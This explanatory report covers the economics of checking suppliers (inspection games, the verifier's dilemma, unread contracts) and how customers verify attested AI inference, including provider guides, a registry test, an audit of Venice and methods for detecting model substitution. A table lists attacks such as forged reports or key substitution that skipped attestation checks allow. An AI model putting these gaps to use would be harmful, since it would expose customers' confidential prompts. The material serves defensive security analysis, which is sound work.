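Each side's behaviour depends only on the other side's costs and gains. If a regulator doubles the penalty to $1,980, the supplier cheats just as often, and the customer checks about half as often. A low checking rate may therefore be a reasonable response to a supplier with a lot to lose. By the same formula, checking one delivery in 2,000 is enough to keep a supplier from profiting by cheating if getting caught costs at least 1,999 times as much as cheating earns. Unlike raising the penalty, making the check cheaper reduces cheating. If the check cost 10 cents, the supplier would cheat on only 0.01% of deliveries.

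*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) challenges the conclusion that penalties don't affect cheating. The paper simulates a group of citizens, who could commit crimes, and a group of inspectors, who could catch them. People copied others who were doing better rather than calculating the best strategy. This tends to produce cycles. When crime is rare, inspecting isn't worthwhile, so inspectors stop, and crime rises until inspecting is worthwhile again. In a group of limited size, chance eventually breaks the cycle, and all the citizens end up either committing crimes or obeying the law. Crime was more likely to die out when penalties were either high or only slightly larger than the gain from crime, and most likely to take over when they were in between.

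This is a reason not to dismiss penalties, but the model fits a market with a few large AI companies less well than one with many small suppliers who watch each other. When the researchers made inspectors extremely rare, the penalty again made no difference, and the result depended on how common crime was at the start.

A customer can do better by committing to a checking rate in advance. Without that commitment, each delivery in the example costs the customer $1 on average, either for the check or in expected losses. If the customer instead promises to check slightly more than 1% of deliveries, chosen at random, and the supplier believes it, cheating loses the supplier money. The supplier then stops cheating, and the customer spends about one cent per delivery. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls it leadership when the inspector announces a strategy and sticks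 to it, and describes this as a natural fit for such games. Continuing to check is hard once the supplier behaves, because every check then looks like a waste of money. Software that picks deliveries at random and checks them automatically would help.

It also matters whether the supplier can tell when the customer has run out of checks. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector with a limited number of visits, such as one guarding against the theft of nuclear material. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other party obeys the rules only while visits remain. Suppose a customer can make only one check across two deliveries, and the supplier loses as much by getting caught as it gains by cheating. By von Stengel's formula, the customer should check the first delivery only a third of the time. A supplier who sees the customer use the only check on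 the first delivery can safely cheat on the second, so the customer should usually save the check. A customer who has no fixed budget of checks and decides at random for each delivery, independently of the others, avoids this problem.

### Leaving the check to somebody else

In the inspection game, a customer's check protects only that customer. When one check protects everybody, each customer would rather someone else did it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this problem in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma.

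Suppose n customers receive the same product, and one check by any of them protects them all. The supplier cheats with a fixed probability q, which fits honest mistakes better than calculated fraud. A customer who checks pays c. A customer who doesn't check loses L only if the supplier cheats and none of the other n − 1 customers checks, so the average loss is qL(1 − p)^(n−1). As before, customers who sometimes check must find the two costs equal:

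c = qL(1 − p)^(n−1)

Solving for 1 − p gives (c/(qL))^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n customers fail to check is (1 − p)^n, which is:

(c/(qL))^(n/(n−1))

Suppose c = 1 and qL = 10, for example a $1 check against a 1% risk of losing $1,000. A customer with nobody else to rely on would always check. The table shows what happens as the group grows.

| Customers | Chance that a given customer checks | Average number of checks | Chance that nobody checks |
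|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 22.6% | 2.3 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 2.3 | 9.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.23% | 2.3 | Just under 10% |

Here p falls almost as fast as the group grows, so even a very large group carries out only about 2.3 checks on average, and the risk that nobody checks rises towards 10%. The detection formula made a large group look safe because it kept p fixed as the group grew. A supplier who measures the checking rate in a trial with 100 customers therefore can't assume it will hold with 10,000.

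Experiments suggest that people don't free-ride as consistently as the theory predicts. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested groups of various sizes in a laboratory. As predicted, individuals volunteered less often in larger groups. But larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteers at all, which is the opposite of the prediction. The researchers could explain this by assuming that people's choices are partly random. If everybody has at least a small chance of volunteering for no good reason, somebody in a large group probably will.

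Some people also prefer to do the job themselves. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave everyone in a small group a $10 bonus except one member. Any of the others could volunteer to give up a small sum so that this member would get most of the missing $10. Only the first to volunteer paid. People who wanted somebody else to pay had a reason to wait, so the researchers took those who volunteered at the first possible moment to be people who wanted to do it themselves.

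When volunteering cost $1 and was anonymous, 22% of participants were of this type. The share rose to 36% when the researchers announced who had paid, and fell to 15% when volunteering was anonymous and cost $4. If 15% of people are of this type, a random group of ten has a 20% chance of containing none of them, while a group of 100 almost certainly contains several. The researchers think such people help explain why Wikipedia and Linux have so many unpaid contributors.

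Customers probably volunteer to check much less often than these participants volunteered to pay. The participants knew that someone in the room needed help, and they only had to click a button. A customer doesn't know whether there is a fault and may need an afternoon to set up the verifier. Still, the results suggest that a supplier could get more checks by making them easier to run and publicly crediting people who report a problem.

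### The verifier's dilemma

People who are paid to check can report that everything is fine without looking. Researchers who study blockchains, which are shared records kept by many independent computers, call this problem the verifier's dilemma. In their work, "verifier" means the person or company that checks, not the software.

*How to verify computation with a rational network* (Jain, Saxena and colleagues, 2016) describes how the dilemma arose in Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs programs. Miners, the computers that add new entries to Ethereum, were supposed to check every transaction. But they earned rewards for being the first to solve a puzzle, and nothing for checking. A miner that skipped a slow check could get ahead of the others, so the blockchain might have ended up with transactions that nobody had checked.

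Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, state the dilemma as a theorem with three conditions:

- The checker can give only two answers, such as "success" and "fail".
- Honest work always passes the check.
- An honest check costs the checker something.

Under these conditions, no system of rewards and penalties has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium in which the supplier and the checkers are all honest. A pure-strategy Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody chooses at random and nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

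The proof starts from the case where the supplier and all the checkers are honest, so every check ends in "success". A checker who reports "success" without looking gives the same answer and receives the same payment, but avoids the work of checking. Honest checking is therefore not that checker's best choice, so honesty by everyone is not an equilibrium.

The theorem allows outcomes like that of the inspection game, in which checkers sometimes check and suppliers sometimes cheat. It also assumes that checkers care only about their payoff, which leaves out people who check from habit or a sense of duty. But it does mean that a supplier can't solve the problem just by hiring more checkers. Hentschel, Zamski and colleagues (2019) point out in *Flow* that each additional checker has the same reason to approve the work without looking.

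### Making it worthwhile to check

The better a supplier behaves, the larger the reward for finding a fault has to be to make checking profitable. If one delivery in 10,000 is faulty and a check costs $1, the reward has to be more than $10,000. If the supplier never cheats, no reward is large enough.

Planted errors avoid this, because the organiser decides how common they are. If the organiser puts a harmless error into one delivery in 50, a reward of slightly more than $50 for finding it makes a $1 check worthwhile even when the supplier is always honest. In the theorem's terms, honest work no longer always gets the same answer. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to outsourced AI training. The checker reruns a random selection of the training stages to see whether the supplier carried them out, and earns rewards for finding planted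 "flags".

The checkers have to know that there is something to find. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* reports that the software company PC Pitstop hid an offer of a prize in its licence agreement, and four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000. A secret prize gives people no reason to read, but it does show how few of them do. An AI provider could use planted errors both to encourage checking and to measure it. If it told customers that it would occasionally send a bad attestation to those who had agreed to take part, it could count how many customers' software stopped and how many customers reported the problem.

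Another approach is to compare reports from several checkers, which helps when the organiser can't tell who is right. Paying checkers simply for agreeing would be a mistake, because they could all agree on "success" without doing any work. Zhao and colleagues therefore combine comparison with planted flags. In their worked example, half of the training stages contain one of two kinds of flag, and two checkers each examine a random half of the stages. Each checker's payment depends on both reports:

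| First checker reports | Second checker reports | Payment to the first checker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing found | Nothing found | +2.10 |
| Nothing found | A flag | −7.16 |
| A flag | The same flag | +6.47 |
| A flag | Nothing found | −1.54 |

Gains and losses here are measured in units of the cost of checking one stage. A lazy checker who always reports finding nothing often matches the other checker but sometimes pays the large penalty, and loses 0.22 per stage on average. After paying for the work, an honest checker expects to make 0.22 on a stage where they find nothing and 0.47 on one where they find a flag. By the researchers' calculations, honest checking remains the best choice as long as fewer than about 4.5% of stages are dishonest. Checkers could still collude by having one do the work and the others copy the answer. The organiser would then pay for several checks but get only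 one.

A checker who finds a fault also needs an easy way to prove it. Jain and colleagues require suppliers and challengers to put down deposits, and whoever is found dishonest forfeits theirs. To settle a dispute, the two sides narrow it down to one small step. Suppose a supplier multiplies two large tables of numbers, and a challenger says that one entry in the answer is wrong. The challenger publishes its running total for that entry, and the supplier has to point to a step where the total goes wrong. The network then checks only that step instead of repeating the whole calculation. The scheme makes reports of faults more credible, but it still needs at least one participant who is able and willing to check the full answer, and it doesn't guarantee that there will be one.

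The Flow blockchain instead divides the work among checkers. Each examines a few small pieces, and there are enough checkers to almost certainly cover everything. They also have to prove that they did the calculation, so they can't approve a result without checking it. If one honest checker finds an error, the others can confirm it by repeating only the disputed piece.

These schemes work best for people who have registered as checkers and expect payment. Most customers of an AI service have not put down a deposit and would not want to. For them, the most useful change is probably to make checking very easy. The theorem still applies if checking takes any effort at all, but Jain and colleagues assume that most of the miners who referee disputes will do so without a reward if the effort is small enough. Customers may be equally willing if their software runs the check for them.

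### The informed minority

In a similar debate, lawyers and economists have argued for decades about what stops sellers from filling a product's standard contract with unfair terms when hardly anyone reads it. One answer is the informed-minority hypothesis, which the legal scholar Alan Schwartz and the economist Louis Wilde set out in 1979. If enough buyers read the contract and go elsewhere when the terms are bad, a seller in a competitive market will offer good terms to keep them. Buyers who never read the contract get the same terms, as long as the seller can't tell the two groups apart.

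Courts have relied on this argument to enforce terms that buyers hadn't read, and scholars have used it to oppose regulation. But for a long time nobody had measured how large the informed minority was.

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 companies that sold software online. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read at most a small part. The share who opened it measures receipt more than checking, since shoppers can open a licence without reading it.

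An early version of *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) gives more detail about a smaller sample of 66 companies. Visitors who opened a licence spent a median of 29 seconds on it, although a typical one would have taken eight to ten minutes to read. The researchers also checked whether shoppers were learning about licences from review sites, and found that shoppers had looked at such information there in three of more than 148,000 visits to the software companies.

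They then estimated how many readers it would take to influence a seller. Suppose a better term, such as a year of technical support, costs the seller 20% of the product's price. The seller pays this on every sale, but if it leaves the support out, it loses only the sales to readers who notice and go elsewhere. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so each lost sale costs the seller roughly the full price. The seller will provide the support only if at least 20% of buyers would leave without it, which is about 200 times the share of shoppers who opened a licence. If one shopper in 1,000 reads the licence, the seller would improve only terms that cost less than 0.1% of the price.

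The 20% figure is rough because it uses what companies charged for support, not what support cost them. But the gap is so wide that a more precise estimate probably wouldn't close it. Marotta-Wurgler later told NYU Law Magazine that the hypothesis "doesn't appear to hold water" in this market.

Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it. Those who did read it were just as likely to buy the product when the terms were one-sided, so even they did little to discipline sellers. Similarly, if a supplier puts a "verify" button on its front page, few customers may press it, and fewer still may cancel a contract over what they find.

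These findings don't prove that software licences are unfair, since sellers may offer reasonable terms to protect their reputation. Shoppers seem to rely on that. In the early version of the study, shoppers were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free products, where they had less reputation to judge by. If customers of AI services behave the same way, the best-known providers will get the fewest checks per customer.

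A small minority of customers can have more influence over signatures and attestations than over licences. Refusing to buy because of a licence loses the seller one sale, while publishing a false signature may also drive away customers who never check. Suppose that a published failure would drive away half of a supplier's customers, and that one customer in 2,000 checks and reports any fault. If the supplier has 10,000 customers and cheats them all, it can expect to lose about half its revenue, so cheating is profitable only if it saves about half the price. If the supplier has only 100 customers, the expected loss is about 2.4% of revenue, and secretly switching to a slightly cheaper model could be worth the risk.

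## Attested AI services: what the customer's software must check

Some providers of attested AI services build the check into each request, so customers run it automatically. Others publish instructions and leave customers to install or write the software themselves. Either way, the protection depends on what the software checks, because skipping one step can make the others useless.

### One request, step by step

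Suppose a law firm wants an AI model to summarise a confidential contract. The model runs on a rented server, in a protected environment that the server's operator can't read. The firm runs a small program, called a proxy, that takes prompts from its other software and communicates with the server. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* describes what such a proxy does when the server has an AMD processor.

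The proxy first generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server with a request for the server's public key and for hardware reports that contain the nonce. An earlier report would contain a different number, so the proxy can detect if one is reused.

The evidence covers both the processor and the graphics chip, which does most of the model's calculations. The proxy traces the signature on the processor's report back to AMD and has an Nvidia service check the graphics chip's evidence. It then compares the server's measurements with a list of approved values. These measurements are hashes, recorded at startup, of the firmware, the operating system and the rules about which programs may run. How much assurance a match provides depends on how well the approved values were reviewed.

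Finally, the proxy confirms that the hardware report covers the public key it received. The matching private key exists only inside the protected environment, so nothing outside can decrypt what the proxy sends. The proxy encrypts and sends the contract only after this check succeeds.

The table shows what an attacker could do if the proxy skipped one of these checks. The attacker could be the operator or an intruder who controls the operator's network.

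| Skipped check | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|
| The report answers a fresh nonce | Steal a key from a faulty machine once, then keep presenting that machine's old report after the fault is known |
| The chip maker's signature is valid | Write a false report on any computer |
| The graphics chip is genuine and protected | Read the prompt after it leaves the processor for an unprotected chip |
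| Debugging is off | Use the debugging tools to look inside the protected memory |
| The measurements match approved values | Run a program on genuine hardware that saves every prompt |
| The report covers the public key | Pass on a genuine machine's report with the attacker's own key, then read the prompt |

In the last case, the attacker could forward the contract to the genuine machine and return its summary, so the law firm would have no reason to suspect anything.

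On servers with Intel processors, an Intel service examines the machine and issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes. The proxy checks this token instead of the raw evidence. The proxy has less to do, but the customer has to trust that Intel's service examined the machine properly. Customers who want more assurance can submit the token to Intel and ask for proof that the service ran unmodified code.

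Speed is a weak reason to skip these steps. *OpenPcc*, which describes an open-source system of this kind, reports that the system's checks and encryption added a single-digit percentage to the time the graphics chip spends on a request. Hazy Research found the delay negligible with a large enough model, such as one with 32 billion parameters.

Some services also send a signed receipt with each answer. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a standard format that includes hashes of the model, the prompt and the answer. The customer can recompute the last two to check that nobody altered the text in transit. But Tsyrulnikov warns that the hashes don't prove that the model produced that answer from that prompt. The model's hash also doesn't prove by itself that the server loaded that model, and the receipt doesn't cover the graphics chip. Because the receipt arrives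 after the customer has sent the prompt, it can't protect the prompt or replace the checks made before sending it.

### Who runs the check

Cohere's proxy blocks any session that fails verification, without the option to continue anyway that browsers often give their users. If a deployment keeps failing, Cohere advises customers to check its status in the Model Vault app and contact Cohere support. Customers who do so alert Cohere to the problem, but other customers may not learn of it.

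The app shows a green shield beside each protected model. Clicking it opens a page of details about the hardware, firmware and software. Cohere's documentation calls this display "informational" because nothing ties the details to the connection that carries the customer's prompts. A customer who looks at the shield has therefore checked nothing about their own requests. Only the proxy protects the data, though the display can help a security team review the system.

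The proxy also requests the evidence for everyone who uses it, so those requests don't reveal which customers look more closely.

Customers who don't want to rely on Cohere's list of approved software can check it themselves by looking up each version in a public transparency log and comparing its values with their own measurements of the operating system. Kerner reported in September 2026 that Cohere also planned to publish the source code of all the software that serves the model, so that independent auditors could confirm that it doesn't record or leak data. A few expert reviewers could do this work for all customers, provided that Cohere uses the same list for all of them.

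Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, leaves even less to the customer. The device encrypts a request only for servers whose software appears in Apple's public log, and users don't install or configure anything. But they have to trust Apple, which writes the software on both the device and the server. In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write that Google and Apple worked with Intel and Nvidia on the project, so some of the evidence may now come from chips that Apple did not make. That would partly answer the objection in *OpenPcc* that Apple vouches for itself.

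Tinfoil builds the check into the software that developers use to connect to its service. FrasiertheLion wrote on the company's behalf in an online forum that this software fetches the published measurements, requests the same measurements from the running machine, and confirms that the two match. The measurements cover the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the software that runs it.

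Phala publishes a manual procedure with seven steps, although it recommends its own software to developers. Phala's guide begins with some commands for fetching the report and looking at its contents. It warns that these commands don't verify the hardware signature or the nonce, so a developer who stops there has received the evidence but not checked it. To do the whole job, the developer has to:

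- verify Intel's signature and the state of the firmware
- put the list of keys into a standard form and recompute its hash
- confirm that the report contains that hash and the nonce
- check that the keys have not expired
- work through the log of the machine's startup
- compare the software release with an approved list obtained from somewhere else
- make sure that the connection uses a key from the report.

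Small mistakes can matter here. For example, the guide mentions that a common tool for sorting data doesn't always produce the standard form the second step needs.

Phala's software does much of this automatically but leaves two gaps. According to Phala's product page, it confirms which release the server is running only if the developer supplies a list of accepted hashes. It also doesn't check whether the server's operating system is a production or a development version, so the guide tells developers to run a separate verifier. A development version can include ways for the operator's staff to get in, and the Phala server that intruders breached in November 2026 was running in a developer bypass mode.

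Customers can also use Phala without any of these checks. On its product page, Phala invites developers to send ordinary requests to its address in OpenAI's format. The service returns a receipt, but by then the customer has already sent the prompt.

Some decisions can't be automated until the customer has set a policy. Phala's *TCB and Claims* explains that its receipts mark each claim about a server as asserted, refuted or unknown. If the server's firmware is out of date, the receipt records this, and the customer's policy determines whether to accept the server. If a developer never writes a policy, accurate warnings may have no effect.

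Customers also have to know which machine the evidence describes. The guide explains that Phala's report describes its gateway, the server that passes requests on, and that the evidence about the model's own server varies by provider. Phala's catalogue page for *Claude Opus 4.7* names Anthropic as the provider and lists "Intel TDX", Intel's system for protected environments, under attestation. That listing alone doesn't establish that Claude runs in protected hardware that the customer can verify.

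A similar problem affects companies that rent protected machines from a cloud provider and run their own model. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined the main cloud companies' offerings and found that all of the companies keep control of critical parts of the software that customers have to trust. Some also take part in the attestation process. A customer could therefore run the verifier every time and still rely on the cloud company.

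### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer

OpenAI began testing Private Inference in November 2026. The service keeps prompts and answers encrypted while the model processes them in attested hardware, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI describes the product as an alpha version and has not announced a price, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026). Most OpenAI customers therefore don't yet have an attestation to check.

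Tinfoil argued in 2025 that ChatGPT users would need a way to verify that OpenAI had set up secure hardware correctly and run the right code. It reasoned that a contract can forbid a company to keep data but can't stop a court from ordering the company to hand it over. Tinfoil sells a competing service, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but a court has in fact ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats in a copyright case, as *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* recounts.

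OpenAI and Anthropic also offer ways to monitor misuse without their staff reading customers' data. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* describes an automated review that sends full alerts to the customer, while OpenAI sees only each alert's severity and type of misuse. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic had introduced a 30-day retention period for business customers using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the logs in the customer's cloud account under the customer's own keys. Anthropic still runs the automated monitoring, but the alerts go to the customer.

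A customer who holds the keys can stop others from reading the stored logs, whereas attestation covers the machine while it processes a prompt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out principles for an attested service. It recommends letting the data's owner verify that the program handling the data is the real AI system and not a malicious substitute, but lists this as optional. Without this check, the service might still keep the data confidential, but the owner would have to take the AI company's word for it.

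Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to handle requests from its users' devices. The program on the user's side checks that the server is genuine and unmodified, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). According to Google's technical description, the servers also check each other and can't connect if the check fails. Users take no part in these checks. Google Cloud also offers developers software for building the same kind of check into their own applications, where the protection depends on whether the developer uses it.

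Google also paid for an expert review. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it between April and September 2025, according to NCC Group's *Public Report Google Private AI Compute Review*. They examined the attestation, the transparency log and a relay that hides users' internet addresses. The relay helps protect people who never check anything, because an operator who can't tell users apart will find it hard to serve a faulty version to one of them. Customers have to rely on the attestation and the log to show what has changed since the review.

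### A daily test of the providers

Andrew Miller, who wrote about the Phala breach, runs the registry *Is private inference real yet?*. The table sorts the 22 model entries in the registry's May 2026 copy by result.

| Result | Model entries |
|---|---|
| Passed every required check | 1 |
| Processor's report passed, but the entry fell short on other evidence | 10 |
| Connection failed or timed out | 4 |
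| Provider rejected the model's name | 2 |
| Provider had no attestation for the model | 1 |
| No evidence recorded and no error shown | 4 |

At least six of the 21 gaps therefore reveal little about security. The test may have run during an outage, or used the name of a model that the provider no longer offered. Every entry in the last row is for Tinfoil. The human reviewers who rated Tinfoil more highly had found that its operator could not change any setting that affected the path prompts take. The automated test failed to obtain evidence from Tinfoil, possibly because of a limit of the test.

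The single pass went to a model offered by Venice, an AI service that forwards some requests to other companies. The entry had six ticks and one cross, which was for attestation of the server behind the gateway. Four entries from NEAR AI had the same ticks and cross, but the registry counted them as having gaps. It requires different evidence from different types of service, and evidently didn't require attestation of that server for Venice's type. According to the registry, even a full pass doesn't establish, for example, that outsiders can rebuild the software or that nobody can change it without notice.

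NEAR AI earned the better human rating only when the customer used the hermes-agent client program. NEAR AI's gateway would accept any server with up-to-date Intel protection, whatever software it ran. The client made up for this by keeping its own list of approved software for each model. When NEAR AI changed its software, the client stopped working until someone had reviewed the change and updated the list. A customer who connected with a different program would have used the same servers with less protection.

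This client also detected the switch from a DeepSeek model to a Qwen model on 5 May 2026. A program that checked the hardware but not the model's name would have accepted the answer. The registry doesn't record a reason for the switch, but an automatic rule for handling unavailable models could have caused it. Researchers have also developed statistical tests that check the answers themselves for such substitutions.

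The client could catch the switch because the evidence correctly identified the model. A verifier that skips the signature check, as Phala's did, would also accept a token that an attacker had forged. The registry skipped this check too, so some of its ticks could in principle have come from forged tokens.

There were other faults that no client could fix. Every Phala model that the registry tested through RedPill, a marketplace, started from a development version of the operating system. The operator could supply a key at startup and log in to the machine remotely. The hardware measured all this correctly, but that didn't make the setup safe. According to the registry, Phala could close this route by switching to the production version, without changing anything else in its configuration.

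Customers' AI agents can get poor instructions too. Venice had published a guide teaching agents to use its encrypted service. According to the registry, the guide gave the wrong name for the encryption method, linked to a missing page and included none of the standard verification steps. An agent that followed it would have encrypted its messages to whichever key the server offered first, which the registry described as a backdoor created by inattention.

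### An audit of Venice

In August 2026 the developer Bednar published *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, which summarises several days spent testing what attestations from the provider Venice show. Bednar wrote a proxy that lets ordinary applications use Venice's encrypted service, and so knows the system well but has an interest in people using it.

The proxy encrypts a prompt on the customer's computer with a key from an Intel hardware report. Venice's servers receive only the encrypted text. A gateway that Phala operates decrypts it inside a protected environment and forwards it to a second protected machine, which passes it to a server with graphics chips. The customer can't check the second machine directly, so the gateway checks it, and the customer checks that the gateway's software does this. Bednar confirmed the chain as far as the second machine.

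This establishes a good deal. Venice couldn't read the prompts on its own network, and the customer had hardware evidence about the gateway that decrypted them. But the audit also found that the evidence left out much of what a customer would want to know:

- The gateway used a development version of its operating system, and put its program together at startup instead of running a fixed version that the hardware had measured.
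- The operator might have added a key for remote login, and the attestation didn't show whether it had.
- The settings allowed public logs and detailed error messages, which could expose pieces of failed requests.
- On Venice's route, the gateway recorded the result of checking the next machine but didn't stop if the check failed.
- The attestation didn't cover the program that ran the model, or the model's weights.

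Because of the fourth point, the gateway could still send the prompt to the second machine after that machine failed its check. The customer's own check would pass, because the gateway would be running the expected version of its software, working as designed. Because of the last point, customers couldn't tell from the evidence which model had answered them. The evidence could support a claim that Venice's network never had access to the text, but not a claim that a tested model had produced the answer.

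Bednar still concludes that the attestation gives customers much more evidence than an ordinary provider's promise not to keep logs. That seems fair, as long as customers know which parts of the system the evidence covers, which few could have worked out from the phrase "private inference".

The encrypted service was also less useful than the ordinary one. It couldn't encrypt the structured commands that AI agents use to run programs or look things up, so the proxy had to guess them from the model's text. Bednar found that a coding agent worked for a few exchanges and then broke. Customers who need agents therefore have a reason to give up the service they can verify, even if the check is easy.

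### Proof that the model passed a safety test

The services described so far mostly use attestation to protect privacy. Attestable Audits, Schnabl and colleagues' design, uses it to show that the model answering a customer is the one that earned a published safety score. The AI company can keep its model secret from the auditor, and the auditor can keep its test questions secret from the company. Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder to train a model to pass.

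The audit takes place inside a protected environment. The company and the auditor each check the environment's hardware report, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The environment runs the test, calculates a single overall result, and produces a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test. A public transparency log stores the statement.

When the company later offers the model to users, a new protected environment downloads the audit statement from the log. The company loads its model, and the environment hashes it. If the hash doesn't match the one in the statement, the environment shuts down. The user sends an encrypted prompt and gets back the answer with another signed statement, which links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

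The comparison of hashes happens without the user's help, but it protects only people who have reached a genuine environment running the approved software. A dishonest company could send them to an ordinary server instead. Before sending a prompt, the user, or software acting for the user, must therefore check the hardware report and encrypt the prompt with the key in that report. After receiving the answer, the user or software must check the final statement against the log. One of them must also decide whether the score is good enough for the intended use. Software can do all of this automatically, except that someone must set the minimum score.

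A user who skips the first check might send a private prompt to the wrong machine. A user who skips only the second would keep the prompt private but would have no proof that the answer came from the audited model. If both checks pass and the model still behaves badly, the user can show the statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on Amazon's protected hardware. That hardware couldn't use a graphics chip, so the prototype was slow and expensive. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. The same model cost $2.61 on a similar processor without the protection, so the protection itself accounted for some of the extra cost. The researchers expect that hardware with protected graphics chips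 could reduce the overhead to about five times the ordinary cost.

The model also had to be compressed through quantization to fit in memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. The design allows a company to audit a compressed model and serve the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from the full one. Users would then have proof of how the two models are related, but the published score would be for the compressed model, which they are not using. Compression might change which requests a model refuses, so for a safety test users would need separate evidence that the two models behave alike.

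The signed result is also only as informative as the test. A model can do well on a benchmark and still fail on requests the benchmark doesn't include. If the questions are secret, users have to trust the auditor's choice of them. Attestation removes the need to trust the company's report of its score, but it can't show that the score measures the right thing.

### How many customers verify

Cohere's and Phala's verification guides, Miller's registry, Bednar's audit and the paper on Attestable Audits all explain what a check can establish, but none gives the share of customers who run one.

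How often the checks run probably depends more on the service's design than on its customers. Cohere's proxy and Apple's devices won't send a request without running the check, so nearly all requests sent through them should be checked. A developer who sends plain requests to Phala checks nothing beforehand, and one who uses Phala's software without a list of approved releases runs only part of the check. An average across these services would hide these differences.

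Providers could publish more than they do. Phala, for example, could disclose how many paying customers request a hardware report before their first prompt of the day, and how many customers' programs stop when Phala deliberately sends them a faulty report.

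## Model-identity tests, hospital validation and content labels

Customers can use hardware attestation to check which model a server has loaded, but many AI services don't offer it. Their customers can ask for another kind of proof or test the answers themselves. Model identity is only one thing to check. A hospital that buys predictive software needs to know whether it works on the hospital's own patients, and someone looking at a picture online may want to know whether AI made it.

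### Which model answered

A provider can save money by using a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for, and the customer can rarely tell from a single answer. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such substitutions at three "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 at a discount or in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. They tested eight models at each reseller. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini, for example, answered like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

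Models served by official resellers and cloud companies can also differ from the originals. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 audit of nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. At 11 of 31 endpoints, the answers differed statistically from those of the models Meta had released. Some of these companies may have compressed the right model rather than swapped it for another.

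### Proofs from the provider

A provider can prove mathematically that it ran the right model, but a full proof is slow. For Llama-2-7B, a fairly small model, one leading system took 388 seconds to prove a single run. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose checking a random sample of the calculation instead:

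1. The developer publishes a digest of the model's weights when training ends.
2. For each request, the provider records the value of every artificial neuron in the model. It sends the customer the answer and a digest of this record, so it can't change the record later without being caught.
3. The customer's software replies with a random number. This picks out one neuron in the last layer, one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
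4. The provider reveals the values and weights needed to check that path, with evidence that they belong to the two digests.
5. The customer's software recalculates each neuron on the path and rejects the answer if any value is wrong.

In step 5, the software checks that each neuron's value a_j satisfies

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i)

where the a_i are the values of the neurons feeding into it, the w_ij are the weights on those connections, and φ is a fixed function. A provider that ran another model would have a record that doesn't fit the published weights.

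The provider needs about 6 milliseconds to commit to its record, and the customer needs about 12 to check the proof. The proof is about 3.4 MB, which is a lot to send with a short answer. The customer has to store only the digest of the weights, but also has to know that it belongs to the model they were promised, just as someone checking a signed model file has to know whose key to expect.

The method works best against a provider that runs a different model. It distinguished the chat version of Llama-2-7B from the base version, and all the researchers' attempts to forge a matching record failed. A more careful cheat could alter a single neuron. If that neuron is in a layer of 4,000, a random path has a 1 in 4,000 chance of passing through it, and the customer would need to check about 2,800 paths to have an even chance of catching the change. Anchuri and colleagues say that protecting language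 models against every kind of cheating is still an open problem. Their proofs also reveal some of the model's weights, which a company that keeps its model secret may not accept.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that keeps the weights secret by having the provider's own protected hardware repeat part of the work. The method divides the model into blocks of consecutive layers. While answering a request, the provider saves the values that pass between blocks and sends the customer hashes of them. The customer can later choose any block, and the protected hardware reruns it and reports whether the result matches. The provider must not know in advance which block the customer will choose, because it could then cheat only in the blocks that won't be checked.

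On two language models, this recording added 4% to 15% to the time per request, and checking a block took 6 to 27 seconds. A customer that sends 100,000 requests a month might check one block from each of 100 requests chosen at random. At 12.5 seconds per block, a typical figure for the smaller model, the checks would take about 21 minutes of computing. If the provider used another model for 5% of requests, the customer would have a 99.4% chance of checking at least one of those requests.

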